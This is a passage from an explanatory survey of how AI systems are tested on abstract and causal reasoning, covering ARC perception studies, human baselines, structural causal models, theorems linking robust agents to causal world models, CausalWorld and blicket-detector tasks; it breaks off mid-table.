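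The descriptions helped on all three tests. GPT-4o rose from 8% to 20% on Mini-ARC, which uses small grids, and from 62% to 73% on Bongard-LOGO, where the solver identifies the concept a set of drawings shares. LLaVA-1.5, a weaker model, rose from 22% to 34.5% on ACRE, where the solver predicts whether a group of objects will activate a board. When GPT-4o wrote the descriptions for LLaVA, LLaVA's ACRE score rose to 82.5%. GPT-4o scored 93% by itself, so most of the gap between the two models on this test came from how well they read the images.

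Wang and colleagues also read the models' written reasoning and assigned each failure to the first step that went wrong. They attribute about 80% of failures to perception. In the ordinary one-stage tests, they counted 103 of 120 failures (86%) as perception failures.

This method overstates the role of perception because a model that misreads an image might have missed the rule anyway. On 50 Mini-ARC tasks, the descriptions cut perception errors from 39 to 24, but correct answers rose by only seven. Reasoning errors rose from five to 13, which accounts for the other eight tasks. Similarly, on Bongard-LOGO, perception errors fell by 19, while correct answers rose by 11 and reasoning errors by eight. On these two tests, removing a perception error led to a correct answer only about half the time.

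Wang and colleagues argue that any gain must come from better perception, because the second stage requires the same inference as before. But writing descriptions also gives the model more text to work with before it answers, which can help by itself. Having the model write equally long but irrelevant text as a control would separate the two effects.

GPT-4o and LLaVA-1.5 are also much older than the systems that now lead on ARC, so the 80% figure is weak evidence about current models. Misread images can't explain failures on the standard ARC tests, because models nearly always receive digits instead of images.

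### Is finding the objects part of the reasoning?

One objection to this experiment is that picking out the right objects is itself part of abstraction. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) attributes ARC's difficulty to the need to discover structure in what the solver perceives, which takes both perception and abstraction. Objects are also the first kind of core knowledge that Chollet lists.

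Suppose an input grid contains a green cross, which could be described as one cross, two overlapping bars, or four arms around a central cell. If the horizontal bar turns red in the output, the useful description is two bars, but a solver can only discover this by comparing the input with the output. A model that sees only the input may write "a green cross", which is accurate but leaves out the bars that the rule depends on. Wang and colleagues also instructed their models to look for features that people notice, such as objects, shapes and colours, so some of the benefit may come from help with abstraction.

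The objection doesn't apply to simple misreadings, such as seeing ten columns where there are nine or writing the wrong digit for a colour, because these aren't failures of abstraction. Beger and colleagues found such errors, or slightly misplaced objects, in 49% of o3's assessable image responses, 60% of Claude's and 77% of Gemini's. Errors this frequent make image scores a poor measure of how well these models infer rules. Text input avoids most misreadings, but the solver still has to decide which cells belong together.

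### Correct grids from unintended rules

Beger and colleagues graded the rules by hand to look for false successes. A rule was "correct-intended" if it captured the designers' idea, "correct-unintended" if it fitted the demonstrations in some other way, and "incorrect" if it didn't fit them. One team member graded each rule and another reviewed it. Four people also independently graded a sample of 192 rules, and any two of them agreed 85% of the time on average.

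In one puzzle, the intended rule is to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini instead sorted the shapes by size and then by the number that stands for their colour, and removed the first two. This rule fit the demonstrations but produced the wrong grid for the query. In another puzzle, the answer is the colour in the middle of the input. Claude looked for the numbers that appear least often and chose the second smallest of them, which happened to give the right answer.

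With text, about 27% of the correct grids from o3 and Gemini came with an unintended or incorrect rule, compared with 19% for Claude and 7% for people.

Unintended rules work less well than intended ones. The percentages that Beger and colleagues report imply that o3 stated the intended rule for about 275 text queries and got 96% of those grids right. It stated an unintended rule that fitted the demonstrations for about 137 queries and got only 55% right. So a single query detects nearly half of these unintended rules and misses the rest.

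The difference between 27% and the human figure of 7% is uncertain. Graders could not classify 19% of the rules that people gave for correct grids. If all of those rules were unintended, the human figure would be 26%, though many were probably just too vague to classify. The study that supplied the human data also did not collect rules for wrong grids. *Exploring Human Behavior During Abstract Rule Inference and Problem Solving* (Ahn, 2026) reports that people make wrong generalisations too.

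People also saw colours, while the models received numbers, which have a natural order that colours lack. Nobody has tested whether people would use the same numerical shortcuts if they received digits. The difference in input may also explain why the models' rules mentioned cells, rows and values more often, while people wrote more about objects and shapes. When o3 received images instead, 30% of its correct grids still came with an unintended or incorrect rule, but it could use Python to turn the images into numbers.

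Replacing the ten digits with other symbols tests more directly whether a model relies on numbers. In a preliminary experiment, Beger and colleagues did this for ARC's public evaluation tasks, using symbols such as "!" and "?". The intended rules stayed the same, but GPT-5.2's average score fell from 79% to 65% on ARC-AGI-1 and from 23% to 15% on ARC-AGI-2. GPT-5.2 may have used the numbers as shortcuts, or it may have had more practice with grids of digits. Either way, most of its successes on ARC-AGI-1 did not depend on the digits.

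### Does a model use the rule it states?

A model may not have used the rule it writes down. Beger and colleagues checked for this and found that more than 90% of each model's grids followed from its stated rules, with both text and images.

When a model's grid is wrong, a stated rule that matches it is good evidence of how the model reached it. If the stated rule is to remove the smallest shapes, and the wrong grid lacks exactly those shapes, the model very likely used that rule. When the grid is right, the intended rule and the unintended one both produce it, so the model could have used either. In the row puzzle, for example, a model could fill the row with its only colour and describe this as filling it with the largest number. The figures for false successes depend on these cases. A better test would add queries where the two rules give different answers and check which rule the model's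 answers follow.

In about 6% of o3's correct text grids, the stated rule did not fit the demonstrations. In these cases, o3 was lucky, used a different rule or described its rule badly.

The rules that models give also vary from one attempt to the next. When Beger and colleagues ran each model three times on 48 queries, each model's rule received the same grade all three times for only 54% to 56% of the queries. An unintended rule therefore doesn't show that a model lacks the intended idea. Across all the graded text runs, o3 produced the intended rule at least once for 86% of the queries, and at least one of the three models did so for 95%.

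### How researchers measure human performance

Combining attempts also raises human scores. At least one person gave the intended rule for 99% of the ConceptARC queries, but people got only 73% of the grids right on their first attempt. Whether AI has reached human level therefore depends on which human figure we compare it with.

In *H-ARC*, the largest study of people on ARC-AGI-1, LeGris, Vong and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,729 online workers and typically gave each five random tasks from the 400 public training tasks or the 400 public evaluation tasks. About ten people tried each evaluation task. Participants had up to three attempts per task and learned after each one whether it was correct. They received $10 plus a possible $1 bonus.

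People solved the evaluation tasks 64.2% of the time on average, but 98.8% of the tasks were solved by at least one person. The gap can be this large because only one person in a group of ten has to solve a task for it to count as solved.

LeGris and colleagues note that the average depends on pay, time pressure and who takes part. They regard it as the typical result for a paid online worker at that rate of pay, not a fixed measure of human ability. About a quarter of participants on the evaluation tasks dropped out early. The average would be 55.9% if those participants had failed all their remaining tasks and 68.9% if they had solved them all.

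*ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) tested 407 people in person, paying them $115 to $150 for a 90-minute session and $5 for each task they solved. They solved 62% of the queries they attempted, many of which the designers later dropped. The average was probably lower because the payment scheme gave people a reason to skip hard tasks, and looking at a task for more than five seconds counted as an attempt.

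ARC-AGI-2 includes a task only if at least two people solved one or more of its queries within two attempts. Its human score is therefore 100%, though no single person needs to have achieved that. The filter shows that the tasks are solvable, but it can admit tasks that most people fail. If one person in five can solve a task and ten people try it, at least two will succeed 62% of the time. Keeping only tasks that at least two of ten AI systems had solved would also give AI a score of 100%.

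| Test | What the figure counts | Human score |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1, public evaluation | average, one attempt | 47.8% |
| ARC-AGI-1, public evaluation | average, up to two attempts | 60.2% |
| ARC-AGI-1, public evaluation | average, up to three attempts | 64.2% |
| ARC-AGI-1, public evaluation | tasks solved by at least one person, up to three attempts | 98.8% |
| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private | average | 60% |
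| ARC-AGI-2, after selection | all attempted queries | 66% |
| ARC-AGI-2, after selection | average across tasks | 75% |
| ARC-AGI-2, after selection | tasks at least partly solved by two or more people | 100% |

The 60% comes from a comparison by ARC Prize (2025), which also lists 64.2% as the human average on ARC-AGI-1. ARC Prize says all scores on that page allow two attempts, but 64.2% is the average for three attempts, and the average for two is 60.2%. Even the 60.2% figure slightly favours people, because they learned whether their first answer was right before trying again, while a system such as NVARC submits both answers together.

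### Have AI systems reached human level?

In late 2024, a preview version of o3 scored 76% on hidden ARC-AGI-1 tasks, and 88% with far more computation. Both scores are above the average for the online workers in H-ARC, although those workers were tested on different tasks. But two people who tried all of the original private tasks scored 97% and 98%, according to Chollet and colleagues.

On ARC-AGI-2, Poetiq's refinement loop scored 54% in 2025, slightly below the human average of 60%. The winner of the 2026 contest scored 91.25%, well above every published human average. A score of 100% is not a fair standard for a single system, because that figure comes from how the designers filtered the tasks.

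The number of attempts also matters on ConceptARC. *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (2023) cites a human accuracy of 91%, while Beger and colleagues calculate 73% with data from the same study, probably because they count only first attempts. At 77%, o3 is above the human figure of 73% but well below that of 91%.

Similar averages can also hide large differences on particular puzzles. With text input and access to Python, o3 scored 75.6% on ConceptARC, close to the 73% people scored. It got 80% of the counting queries right, compared with 61% for people. On the "clean up" puzzles, where the solver has to remove stray cells and reproduce everything else, people scored 89% and o3 scored 47%.

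## What does causal structure add to such a test?

o3's scores on the counting and "clean up" puzzles were far apart, but the puzzles differ in their rules, their objects and how much the solver has to draw, so the scores don't show which difference caused the gap. A designer who builds a test from a causal model can change one thing at a time and know exactly what changed.

### Seeing, setting and imagining

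A structural causal model is a set of variables with a function for each that fixes its value from its direct causes and from background factors, the influences that the model doesn't explain. Each function is a mechanism. Ke, Didolkar and colleagues (2021), in *Systematic Evaluation of Causal Discovery in Visual Model Based Reinforcement Learning*, write the mechanism for a variable *X*ᵢ as

*X*ᵢ = *f*ᵢ(direct causes of *X*ᵢ, *N*ᵢ),

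where *N*ᵢ is a background factor independent of those for the other variables. Drawing an arrow from every cause to each of its direct effects gives the model's causal graph.

In a small example, a fair coin sets *X* to 0 or 1. *Y* normally copies *X*, but one time in ten a hidden fault, *U*, flips it. In symbols, *Y* = *X* XOR *U*, where *U* is 1 with probability 0.1, and XOR gives 1 if its two inputs differ and 0 if they match.

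Judea Pearl, who developed much of this theory, distinguishes three kinds of question. An *observational* question is about what to expect after seeing something. For example, if we see that *Y* is 1, *X* is 1 with probability 0.9.

An *interventional* question asks what happens when we set a variable from outside, which cuts the link to its usual causes. If we force *Y* to be 1, we learn nothing about the coin, so *X* is 1 with probability 0.5. If we set *X* to 0, *Y* is 1 with probability 0.1. Observing *X* = 0 gives the same probability, because *X* and *Y* have no common cause in this model.

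*Counterfactual* questions ask what would have happened in a case we have already observed. Suppose we saw *X* = 1 and *Y* = 0. What would *Y* have been if *X* had been 0? The calculation has three steps:

1. *Abduction*: work out the background factors from what we saw. *Y* differs from *X*, so *U* must be 1.
2. *Action*: set *X* to 0 and keep *U* as it was.
3. *Prediction*: run the mechanism again. *Y* = 0 XOR 1 = 1.

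*Y* would certainly have been 1, because the observation showed that the fault was active in this case. In a new case, however, setting *X* to 0 gives *Y* = 1 only one time in ten.

Two alternative models show that each kind of question requires more knowledge than the one before. In the reversed model, the coin sets *Y*, and *X* = *Y* XOR *U*. In the two-fault model, *X* still causes *Y*, but one fault can flip *Y* only when *X* is 0, and another only when *X* is 1. The faults are independent, and each has probability 0.1.

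| Probability that *Y* = 1 | Original model | Two-fault model | Reversed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| after seeing *X* = 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| after setting *X* to 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| had *X* been 0, after seeing *X* = 1 and *Y* = 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |

The three models produce identical data if we only observe. An experiment that sets *X* can rule out the reversed model, but no such experiment can separate the other two, because we can never run the same case with *X* at both 0 and 1. In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) proves more generally that even perfect knowledge of what every action leads to doesn't always settle counterfactual questions. Settling them also requires knowing the background factors and how they carry over from one action to another.

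### Why separate mechanisms help when conditions change

Many researchers describe a distribution shift as an intervention on one or a few mechanisms. If the mechanisms are separate, the others stay usable. Suppose someone swaps the fair coin for one that gives *X* = 1 only 10% of the time. The mechanism for *Y* hasn't changed, so when *X* is 1, *Y* is still 1 with probability 0.9. But the probability that *X* is 1 given *Y* = 1 falls from 0.9 to 0.5. A system that had learned only to guess *X* from *Y* would have to relearn that relationship, while one with the causal model would only have to update its estimate of the coin's bias.

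*An Analysis of the Adaptation Speed of Causal Models* (2020) supports this for models with one cause and one effect. When the shift changes the cause, the model with the correct causal direction adapts faster by a large factor. This advantage can disappear when the shift changes how the cause produces the effect. For example, if the coin stays fair but the probability of the fault rises to 0.3, the 0.9 becomes 0.7 in both directions, and either model needs only one new number.

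Correlations that come from a common cause are less dependable. Suppose half of all days are hot. On hot days, an ice-cream van and a swimming pool are each busy with probability 0.9, independently of each other. On other days, each is busy with probability 0.1, again independently. When the van is busy, the pool is busy 82% of the time. In winter, when no day is hot, this drops to 10%, even though heat affects the van and the pool as before. A system that had learned to predict a busy pool from a busy van would fail in winter, but one that had learned how heat affects each of them would not.

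Knowing the causal graph helps with only some shifts. *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations* (2026) compares models with and without the correct graph on the same data. When the models could observe everything, the graph made no difference to their out-of-distribution error. One likely reason is that these models could learn the useful dependencies from the data alone. The graph did help when the models could observe only part of the environment and when the layout changed.

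Some shifts are also hard to describe as interventions, such as the appearance of new variables or a change in how cases are selected for the data. A grid puzzle would introduce a new variable if it contained a kind of object that the designer's model doesn't include.

### Must an adaptable system learn a causal model?

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, prove that a system must learn what causes what to cope with a wide enough range of shifts, and cannot rely on some other inductive bias instead.

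In their setting, an agent makes one decision and receives a payoff that depends on the decision and on the environment. Its regret is the gap between its expected payoff and that of the best possible policy. The shifts are *local interventions*, which change a variable without reference to any other, for example by fixing its value, adding a constant or swapping 0 and 1. The shifts also include random mixtures of these, such as applying one with probability 0.3 and another with probability 0.7.

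Richens and Everitt prove that if an agent chooses optimally under all of these shifts, its choices determine the causal graph, and all the probabilities in it, for every variable that influences the payoff directly or indirectly. If the agent's regret is never more than δ, its choices determine an approximate model. The model's errors grow in proportion to δ while δ is small, and some weak causal links may be missing. They also prove the converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough to keep regret low.

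The proof needs several assumptions:

- The agent's decision doesn't change the environment variables that its payoff depends on. This holds for someone forecasting the weather but not for a robot moving blocks.
- No single policy is best in every environment. Otherwise the agent would have nothing to adapt to.
- The environment isn't one of the rare, finely balanced cases in which a variable influences others but never changes the expected payoff.
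- The agent knows which shift has occurred. This makes the theorem stronger, because coping with unannounced shifts requires at least as much knowledge.

Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have received a certain treatment. The doctor knows about the treatment but can't experiment on the patients to see what has changed. To keep making good decisions, the doctor must know how the treatment affects diseases and how the diseases produce symptoms.

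*Summary of Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model*, a post on the Alignment Forum, gives the intuition. To keep its payoff high when something disturbs the payoff's direct causes, an agent must know how those causes affect the payoff. The same goes for the causes of those causes, and so on.

The proof turns this into a way of measuring probabilities from an agent's choices. In the coin example, suppose an agent bets on the value of *Y* without seeing either variable, and wins 1 if it is right. We want to find *p*, the probability that *Y* is 1 after we set *X* to 0. We tell the agent that with probability *q* we will set *X* to 0 and let *Y* follow, and that otherwise we will set *Y* to 1 directly. A bet on 0 wins with probability *q*(1 − *p*), and a bet on 1 wins with probability *qp* + (1 − *q*). These are equal when

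*q* = 1 / [2(1 − *p*)].

We then repeat the question with different values of *q* to find the value at which the agent changes its bet. An optimal agent changes at *q* = 5/9, which gives *p* = 0.1. A similar series of bets with *X* set to 1 gives 0.9. The two figures differ, so we can infer from the agent's bets alone that *X* influences *Y*.

Regret makes our estimate of *p* less precise. If the agent may lose up to 0.05 in expected winnings, it can change its bet anywhere between *q* = 0.53 and *q* = 0.58, so our estimate could be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.14.

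For test designers, the main limit is the number of shifts a benchmark can include. The theorem requires low regret under all mixtures of local interventions on all the environment variables, and a benchmark can cover only a few of these. Richens and Everitt expect an agent that can handle fewer shifts to have less complete causal knowledge. So a system that passes five labelled shifts may know little beyond the mechanisms involved in those five.

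The theorem also doesn't show that training will produce a causal model. In the coin example, no amount of passive data can distinguish the original model from the reversed one, so an agent trained only on such data cannot learn the direction without further assumptions. The theorem shows that someone could reconstruct a causal model from an agent's choices, not that the agent stores or uses an explicit one. The reconstructed model would be a graph with probabilities but without the background factors, so the result covers observational and interventional questions but not counterfactual ones.

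Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, prove a version of the result for agents whose actions change their environment, such as a robot in a factory. The assumption that the agent's decision leaves its environment unchanged is therefore less restrictive than it seemed.

### New goals in the same environment

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) examines what information an agent must have when its goals change but its environment stays the same. The paper defines a world model as an estimate of the probability *P* that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state.

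They assume a finite environment with fixed probabilities, in which the agent sees the full state and can get from any state to any other. The agent must handle goals made up of as many as *n* subgoals in sequence. On each goal, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Its choices then determine an estimate of every *P* with an error of at most

√[2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))].

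Suppose an event has probability 0.1. An agent that meets the standard with δ = 0.1 on goals of 201 steps must have a model that estimates this probability to within about 0.03. This error bound shrinks as the number of steps *n* grows, so even an agent that often fails must have an accurate model if it meets the standard on very long goals.

The proof again uses choices between two bets. Suppose a button opens a door 30% of the time. We give the agent the goal of pressing the button 100 times and winning one of two bets: that the door opens at most *k* times, or that it opens more than *k* times. The agent must commit to one bet with its first action. A good agent picks "more than *k*" for every *k* up to 29 and "at most *k*" from 30 onwards, which shows that it puts the probability near 30%. An agent that pursues only immediate outcomes doesn't need to know the probabilities, and Richens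 and colleagues prove that its choices reveal nothing about them.

Real agents rarely meet a standard that applies to every goal. In an experiment with 20 states and five actions, the trained agents failed completely on some goals, but the method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error because the agents did well on most long goals. Nayebi proves a similar result that requires only low average regret and allows agents to act at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the original theorem to agents that see only part of their environment.

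The 2024 and 2025 results show that adapting to a changed environment takes more causal knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one. Suppose an agent's state consists of two variables, *X* and *Y*, and the agent knows how likely each action is to lead to each pair of values. It can then plan for any goal without knowing whether *X* causes *Y* or the reverse. It needs to know the direction only when someone changes one of the mechanisms that determine *X* and *Y*. A test that varies only the goals therefore can't show that a system knows which of two simultaneous variables causes the other.

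### What the designer controls

A designer who has written the mechanisms can label each shift with what changed and calculate by how much. If only the coin changes, and the probability of *X* = 1 moves from 0.5 to 0.1, the total variation distance between the old and new distributions is exactly 0.4. With ARC, researchers have to estimate how far a hidden task lies from the public ones.

The designer can also compute exact answers to counterfactual questions. Real-world data never contain these answers, because nobody can observe what didn't happen. In a simulation, the designer saves the value of *U*, changes *X* and runs the program again.

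Finally, the designer can control the *size and density of the graph*. Size matters because the number of possible graphs grows extremely fast, from 25 causal graphs without loops for three variables to 29,281 for five. Density is the number of arrows for a given number of variables. Ke and colleagues also vary the length of the chains from cause to effect, and whether the solver can see every variable.

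### A robot and its blocks

Two benchmarks from 2020 and 2021 applied these ideas. They tested systems that learned through long training rather than from a few demonstrations, and those systems are now old. The benchmarks' designs are still useful examples of what labelled shifts can show.

*CausalWorld* (Ahmed, Träuble and colleagues, 2020) simulates a three-fingered robot that has to build shapes out of blocks. The robot's score is the share of the target shape's volume that the blocks fill. The experimenter can intervene on the size, mass and colour of the blocks, as well as on friction, gravity and the robot itself. Each variable has two ranges, A and B. Floor friction, for example, runs from 0.3 to 0.6 in A and from 0.6 to 0.8 in B. The experimenter can train a robot with every variable in A, then move a single variable to B and measure the change in the score.

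Ahmed and colleagues trained 180 agents, using three learning algorithms on four tasks. The agents learned to push, lift and place a single block, but none learned to stack two. Some agents trained in an unchanging environment, some with a new target position in every attempt, and some with every variable changing at once. The last group learned almost nothing, even after 100 million time steps. These agents had no direct information about the new values, whereas the agents in Richens and Everitt's theorem know which shift has occurred.

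The separate tests for pushing show differences that a single overall score would hide. Agents trained in the unchanging environment did badly when the target moved, but well when the block started in a new place. Ahmed and colleagues explain that these agents had already knocked the block into many positions while exploring. The tests are labelled by what the designer changed, which isn't always new to the agent. Agents that had trained with varied targets coped well with new ones. Generalisation largely followed each agent's experience, and nothing in the results suggests that the agents had learned the underlying mechanisms.

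### Blocks, colours and longer causal chains

Ke and colleagues built two simpler kinds of environment, both of which the system sees only as images. In the physics environment, heavier blocks can push lighter ones. A block's shade may indicate its weight, or the system may have to learn the weight by pushing the block. In the chemistry environment, objects stay in place and change colour. Changing one object's colour can change the colours of the objects that depend on it, according to a graph the experimenter chooses.

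In one comparison, networks that represent each object separately did better overall than networks that represent the whole scene at once. Modular networks, which also learn directed links between objects, handled larger graphs best. In the physics environment, they scored over 90 at recognising the correct state ten steps ahead with three objects, but only about 50 with five.

This drop has several possible causes. In the physics environment, every block interacts with every other, so going from three objects to five raises the number of causal links from three to ten. It also makes the chains longer and the images more crowded. The chemistry environment can separate some of these factors. The easiest graphs there were those in which a change to one object affects at most one other, and graphs with long chains were much harder.

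Good predictions often did not lead to good actions. In the physics environment, most networks predicted future states fairly well, but when they had to move the blocks into a target arrangement, most did only slightly better than choosing moves at random. A benchmark that scored only predictions would have made these systems look much more capable than they were.

### Chosen variables, tidy worlds and rival graphs

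One objection to causal tests is that the designer picks the variables in advance, when choosing them may be the hardest part of the problem. In the real world, a system has to work out for itself that weight matters and colour doesn't. Kori and Russo (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models*, also warn against assuming that someone has already specified the right variables and mechanisms.

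The designer can answer this by hiding the variables. Ke and colleagues show the system only pixels, and CausalWorld has an option to do the same. The system then has to find useful variables by itself, which don't have to match the designer's as long as its predictions or actions are right. Using pixels makes the test harder to interpret, because a failure may come from misreading the image, as it often did when models received ARC-style grids as pictures. Running the same test with and without the variables given would show how much of the difficulty comes from finding them.

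These worlds have only a few blocks or colours, fixed rules and no outside interference, because a designer can compute an exact counterfactual only if the program contains everything that matters. This simplicity limits what the tests show about real settings. Passing is much weaker evidence than failing about how a system would perform in a warehouse, since a system that can't tell which of five blocks is heaviest will hardly do better there.

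CausalWorld partly closes this gap. A laboratory can build a real version of its simulated robot for about $5,000, so researchers can check whether a skill learned in simulation also works on real hardware. However, the 2020 experiments were all in simulation, and a real laboratory can't change some of the variables, such as gravity.

A third difficulty is that several causal graphs may fit the few examples the solver sees. This is underdetermination again, and more data of the same kind may not resolve it. The original and reversed coin models, for example, would still be indistinguishable after a million observations. If the test marks "*X* causes *Y*" as right and "*Y* causes *X*" as wrong, the solver can only guess between them.

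When several causal graphs fit the same evidence, designers can give full marks to any of them, which is what Kori and Russo's idea of recovery "up to equivalence" amounts to. They can also add demonstrations that distinguish between the graphs. For example, if we set *X* to 0 ten times and *Y* is 0 every time, this result is about 360 times as likely under the original model as under the reversed one. *ACRE* (2021) supplies all the evidence, while AutumnBench, a set of interactive grid worlds, lets the solver choose its own experiments.

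Ke and colleagues ask the system to predict the results of interventions instead of grading graphs. This works even for a neural network that doesn't output a graph. The demonstrations must still contain enough information to determine the predictions, and for counterfactual questions even experiments may not be enough. For example, after seeing *X* = 1 and *Y* = 0, a solver that doesn't know whether there are one or two faults could defend either 1 or 0.1 as the probability that *Y* would have been 1 if *X* had been 0. To ask that question fairly, the designer has to tell the solver how the fault works.

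## Can AI systems infer cause and effect from a handful of observations?

Developmental psychologists test causal induction in young children with a machine that lights up when certain objects, called blickets, are on it. A child watches a few trials, then has to say which objects are blickets and how to start or stop the machine. Causation always runs from the objects to the machine, so the child only has to work out which objects have an effect. Alison Gopnik and David Sobel introduced the design in 2000, and researchers have since adapted it for AI systems.

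### Two objects and a machine

Suppose one blicket is enough to switch on the machine, and each of two objects, A and B, independently has a 1/2 probability of being a blicket. Four cases are then equally likely: neither is a blicket, only A is, only B is, or both are.

1. We put A and B on the machine together, and it lights up. This rules out "neither". B is a blicket in two of the three remaining cases, so its probability rises to 2/3.
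2. We put A on alone, and the machine lights up. This rules out "only B". B is a blicket in one of the two remaining cases, so its probability returns to 1/2.

The second trial lowers the probability that B is a blicket, even though B wasn't part of that trial. Once we know that A is a blicket, A fully explains the first trial, so the first trial is no longer evidence that B is one too.

The right answer about B is now "cannot be determined", because the trials fit "only A" and "both" equally well. This doesn't depend on the starting value of 1/2. If each object is a blicket with probability *p*, B's probability goes from *p* to 1/(2 − *p*) and back to *p*. With *p* = 0.1, it rises to 0.53 and falls back to 0.1. We would then bet that B is not a blicket, but only because blickets are rare.

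If A had failed to switch on the machine in step 2, the only remaining possibility would be that B is a blicket and A is not. We would be certain of this without ever having tested B alone.

### Six scenes and four queries

*ACRE* turned these experiments into a test for vision systems in 2021. Each of its 30,000 problems has six context images of coloured shapes on a machine that glows when it is on. The first three images introduce the rule by showing one blicket and one other object separately, then together. The other three show new objects in different groups. The system then answers "on", "off" or "undetermined" to four queries about whether certain objects would switch on the machine.

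The queries are of four types. In these examples, each query is about a single object:

| Type | Trials | Query | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | A: on | A | on |
| Indirect | A and B: on; A: off | B | on |
| Screening-off | A and B: on; A: on; B: off | B | off |
| Backward-blocking | A and B: on; A: on | B | undetermined |

In each problem, two queries are "independent", meaning they are about a single object. The other two are "interventional" and ask what would happen if someone added objects to a trial where the machine had stayed off. None of the original objects in such a trial can be a blicket, so the answer depends only on the added ones. The interventional queries therefore don't test the difference between observing a variable and setting it. The designers report results by the four types in the table, not by this division.

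The researchers trained seven neural networks on 6,000 problems. They also built three hybrid systems, in which one network identifies the objects and a separate procedure works out the causes. The table shows some of the results on new problems of the same kind. Random guessing would get a third of the queries right.

| System | All | Direct | Indirect | Screening-off | Backward-blocking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
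| CNN-BERT, the best pure network | 43.6% | 52.2% | 44.5% | 42.6% | 32.2% |
| MXGNet, another pure network | 33.0% | 27.7% | 29.6% | 14.9% | 59.1% |
| Hybrid that counts co-occurrences | 46.6% | 88.9% | 99.3% | 7.2% | 1.7% |
| Hybrid that fits a causal model | 66.3% | 91.6% | 69.3% | 85.4% | 12.0% |

The co-occurrence system treats an object as a blicket if it tends to be present when the machine is on. This works for nearly all direct and indirect queries but almost none of the others, as the designers intended.

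MXGNet scores highest on backward-blocking, but probably only because it often answered "undetermined". Backward-blocking queries make up 26.78% of the total, exactly the share of queries whose answer is "undetermined", so a system that always gave this answer would score 100% on them. The causal hybrid has the opposite problem because it looks for one causal model that fits the six scenes well, while identifying B as undetermined requires finding two models that fit.

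ACRE also has two out-of-distribution splits. In one, the test objects combine shapes, materials and colours in ways that never occur in training, but scores barely changed. In the other, the machine lights up in three of the context images during training but in four during the test. CNN-BERT fell to 39.9%, while the causal hybrid scored 67.4%, about the same as before.

These low scores turned out to reflect weak vision more than weak causal reasoning. *Towards A Unified Neural Architecture for Visual Recognition and Reasoning* (2023) first trained a network to locate objects in ordinary photographs, then trained it on ACRE. The network scored 83.8% on the split with new combinations, where no pure network had exceeded 44% in 2021. When first trained to count objects instead, it scored only 41% to 44%.

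### The same test in words

In *Large Language Models Are Not Strong Abstract Reasoners*, Gendron, Witbrock and colleagues (2023) removed the vision problem by describing the scenes to language models in text, once in words and once as lists of numbers. GPT-4 scored 27.2% on the version in words and 51.2% on the lists of numbers. With three options to choose from, 27.2% is worse than chance, possibly because some replies didn't give any of the options. The much older and smaller GPT-2 scored 37.1% on the version in words, so these figures are a poor guide to causal inference.

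GPT-4 did far better with a different prompt. Qiu, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Phenomenal Yet Puzzling*, found that it answered 64.0% of queries correctly, and every query in 28% of problems. They then had GPT-4 label each object as a blicket, not a blicket or undetermined, and used a short program to answer the queries from these labels. This raised the scores to 78.2% of queries and 45% of problems. When GPT-4 itself applied the labels, it did worse than the program, so some of the original errors came from misapplying a correct rule.

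Qiu and colleagues also let GPT-4 revise any labels that contradicted the context scenes. With one set of labels at a time, the score stayed at 77.8%, but with five sets per round, revision raised it to 82.5%. This check can't catch some mistakes, such as labeling B a blicket when B is undetermined, because that label still fits every scene.

*Comparing Machines and Children* (2023) tested Google's language model LaMDA on blicket tasks, and it did worse on causal reasoning than on anything else in the study. The paper suggests that learning new causal structures may require real-world exploration, not just language. Some later models are evidence against this, because they do very well on blicket tasks despite also learning mainly from text.

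### When both causes are needed

In ACRE, any one blicket switches on the machine. Psychologists call this a disjunctive rule. A machine could instead follow a conjunctive rule and require two blickets at the same time. When either rule is possible, the solver has to infer which one applies as well as which objects are blickets.

*Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists* (Samiei, Yiu and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2014 result in which preschool children readily inferred that both causes were needed when the evidence supported it, while adults tended to assume that either one alone was enough. Children also don't seem to need more exploration for one rule than for the other. In *Learning Causal Overhypotheses through Exploration in Children and Computational Models* (2022), they averaged 12.45 actions when both causes were needed and 12.39 when one was enough.

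In *Language Agents Mirror Human Causal Reasoning Biases*, GX-Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models share the adults' bias. They turned the task into a text game in which a model puts objects on the machine or takes them off, sees whether it lights up, and then answers true-or-false questions about which objects are blickets. The models reliably found the causes when any one was enough to light the machine, but struggled when both were needed, even when the evidence for needing both was equally good or better. The bias appeared in models of different sizes and from different developers, and it persisted across different prompts. Performance fell further as the tasks became more complex. The models' inferences resembled those of human adults, not those of children.

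Their remedy assumes that the model has a skewed prior, meaning that it gives some kinds of rule too little probability before it sees any evidence. It works as follows:

1. Ask the model for many possible rules and discard duplicates.
2. Give every remaining rule the same weight, however often the model proposed it.
3. Have the model choose actions that would eliminate as many of these rules as possible.
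4. Update the list after each result, and repeat.

Suppose only 5% of the rules a model proposes require two causes. Twenty samples then have a 64% chance of including at least one such rule, and 100 samples have a chance of over 99%. Once on the list, that rule counts as much as any other. The list must also include the right pair of objects, which takes more samples when there are many objects. Eight objects, for example, form 28 pairs.

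In games with eight objects, models that started with enough distinct rules did equally well whether the effect required one cause or both. Listing the rules explicitly may help by itself, because the list keeps a record of which ones have been ruled out. But every version of the procedure used a list, and performance still improved as the number of distinct rules grew, which suggests that starting with a wider range of rules also helped.

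### How do reasoning models do?

Samiei and colleagues gave a similar game to six language models and 102 adults. Two of the machine's four objects were causes, and the solver decided what to test and when to stop. Two possible rules and 16 possible sets of causes made 32 hypotheses. In the table, a trial counts as solved only if the solver named exactly the right objects and the right rule.

| Solver | Any one cause is enough | Both causes are needed |
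|---|---|---|
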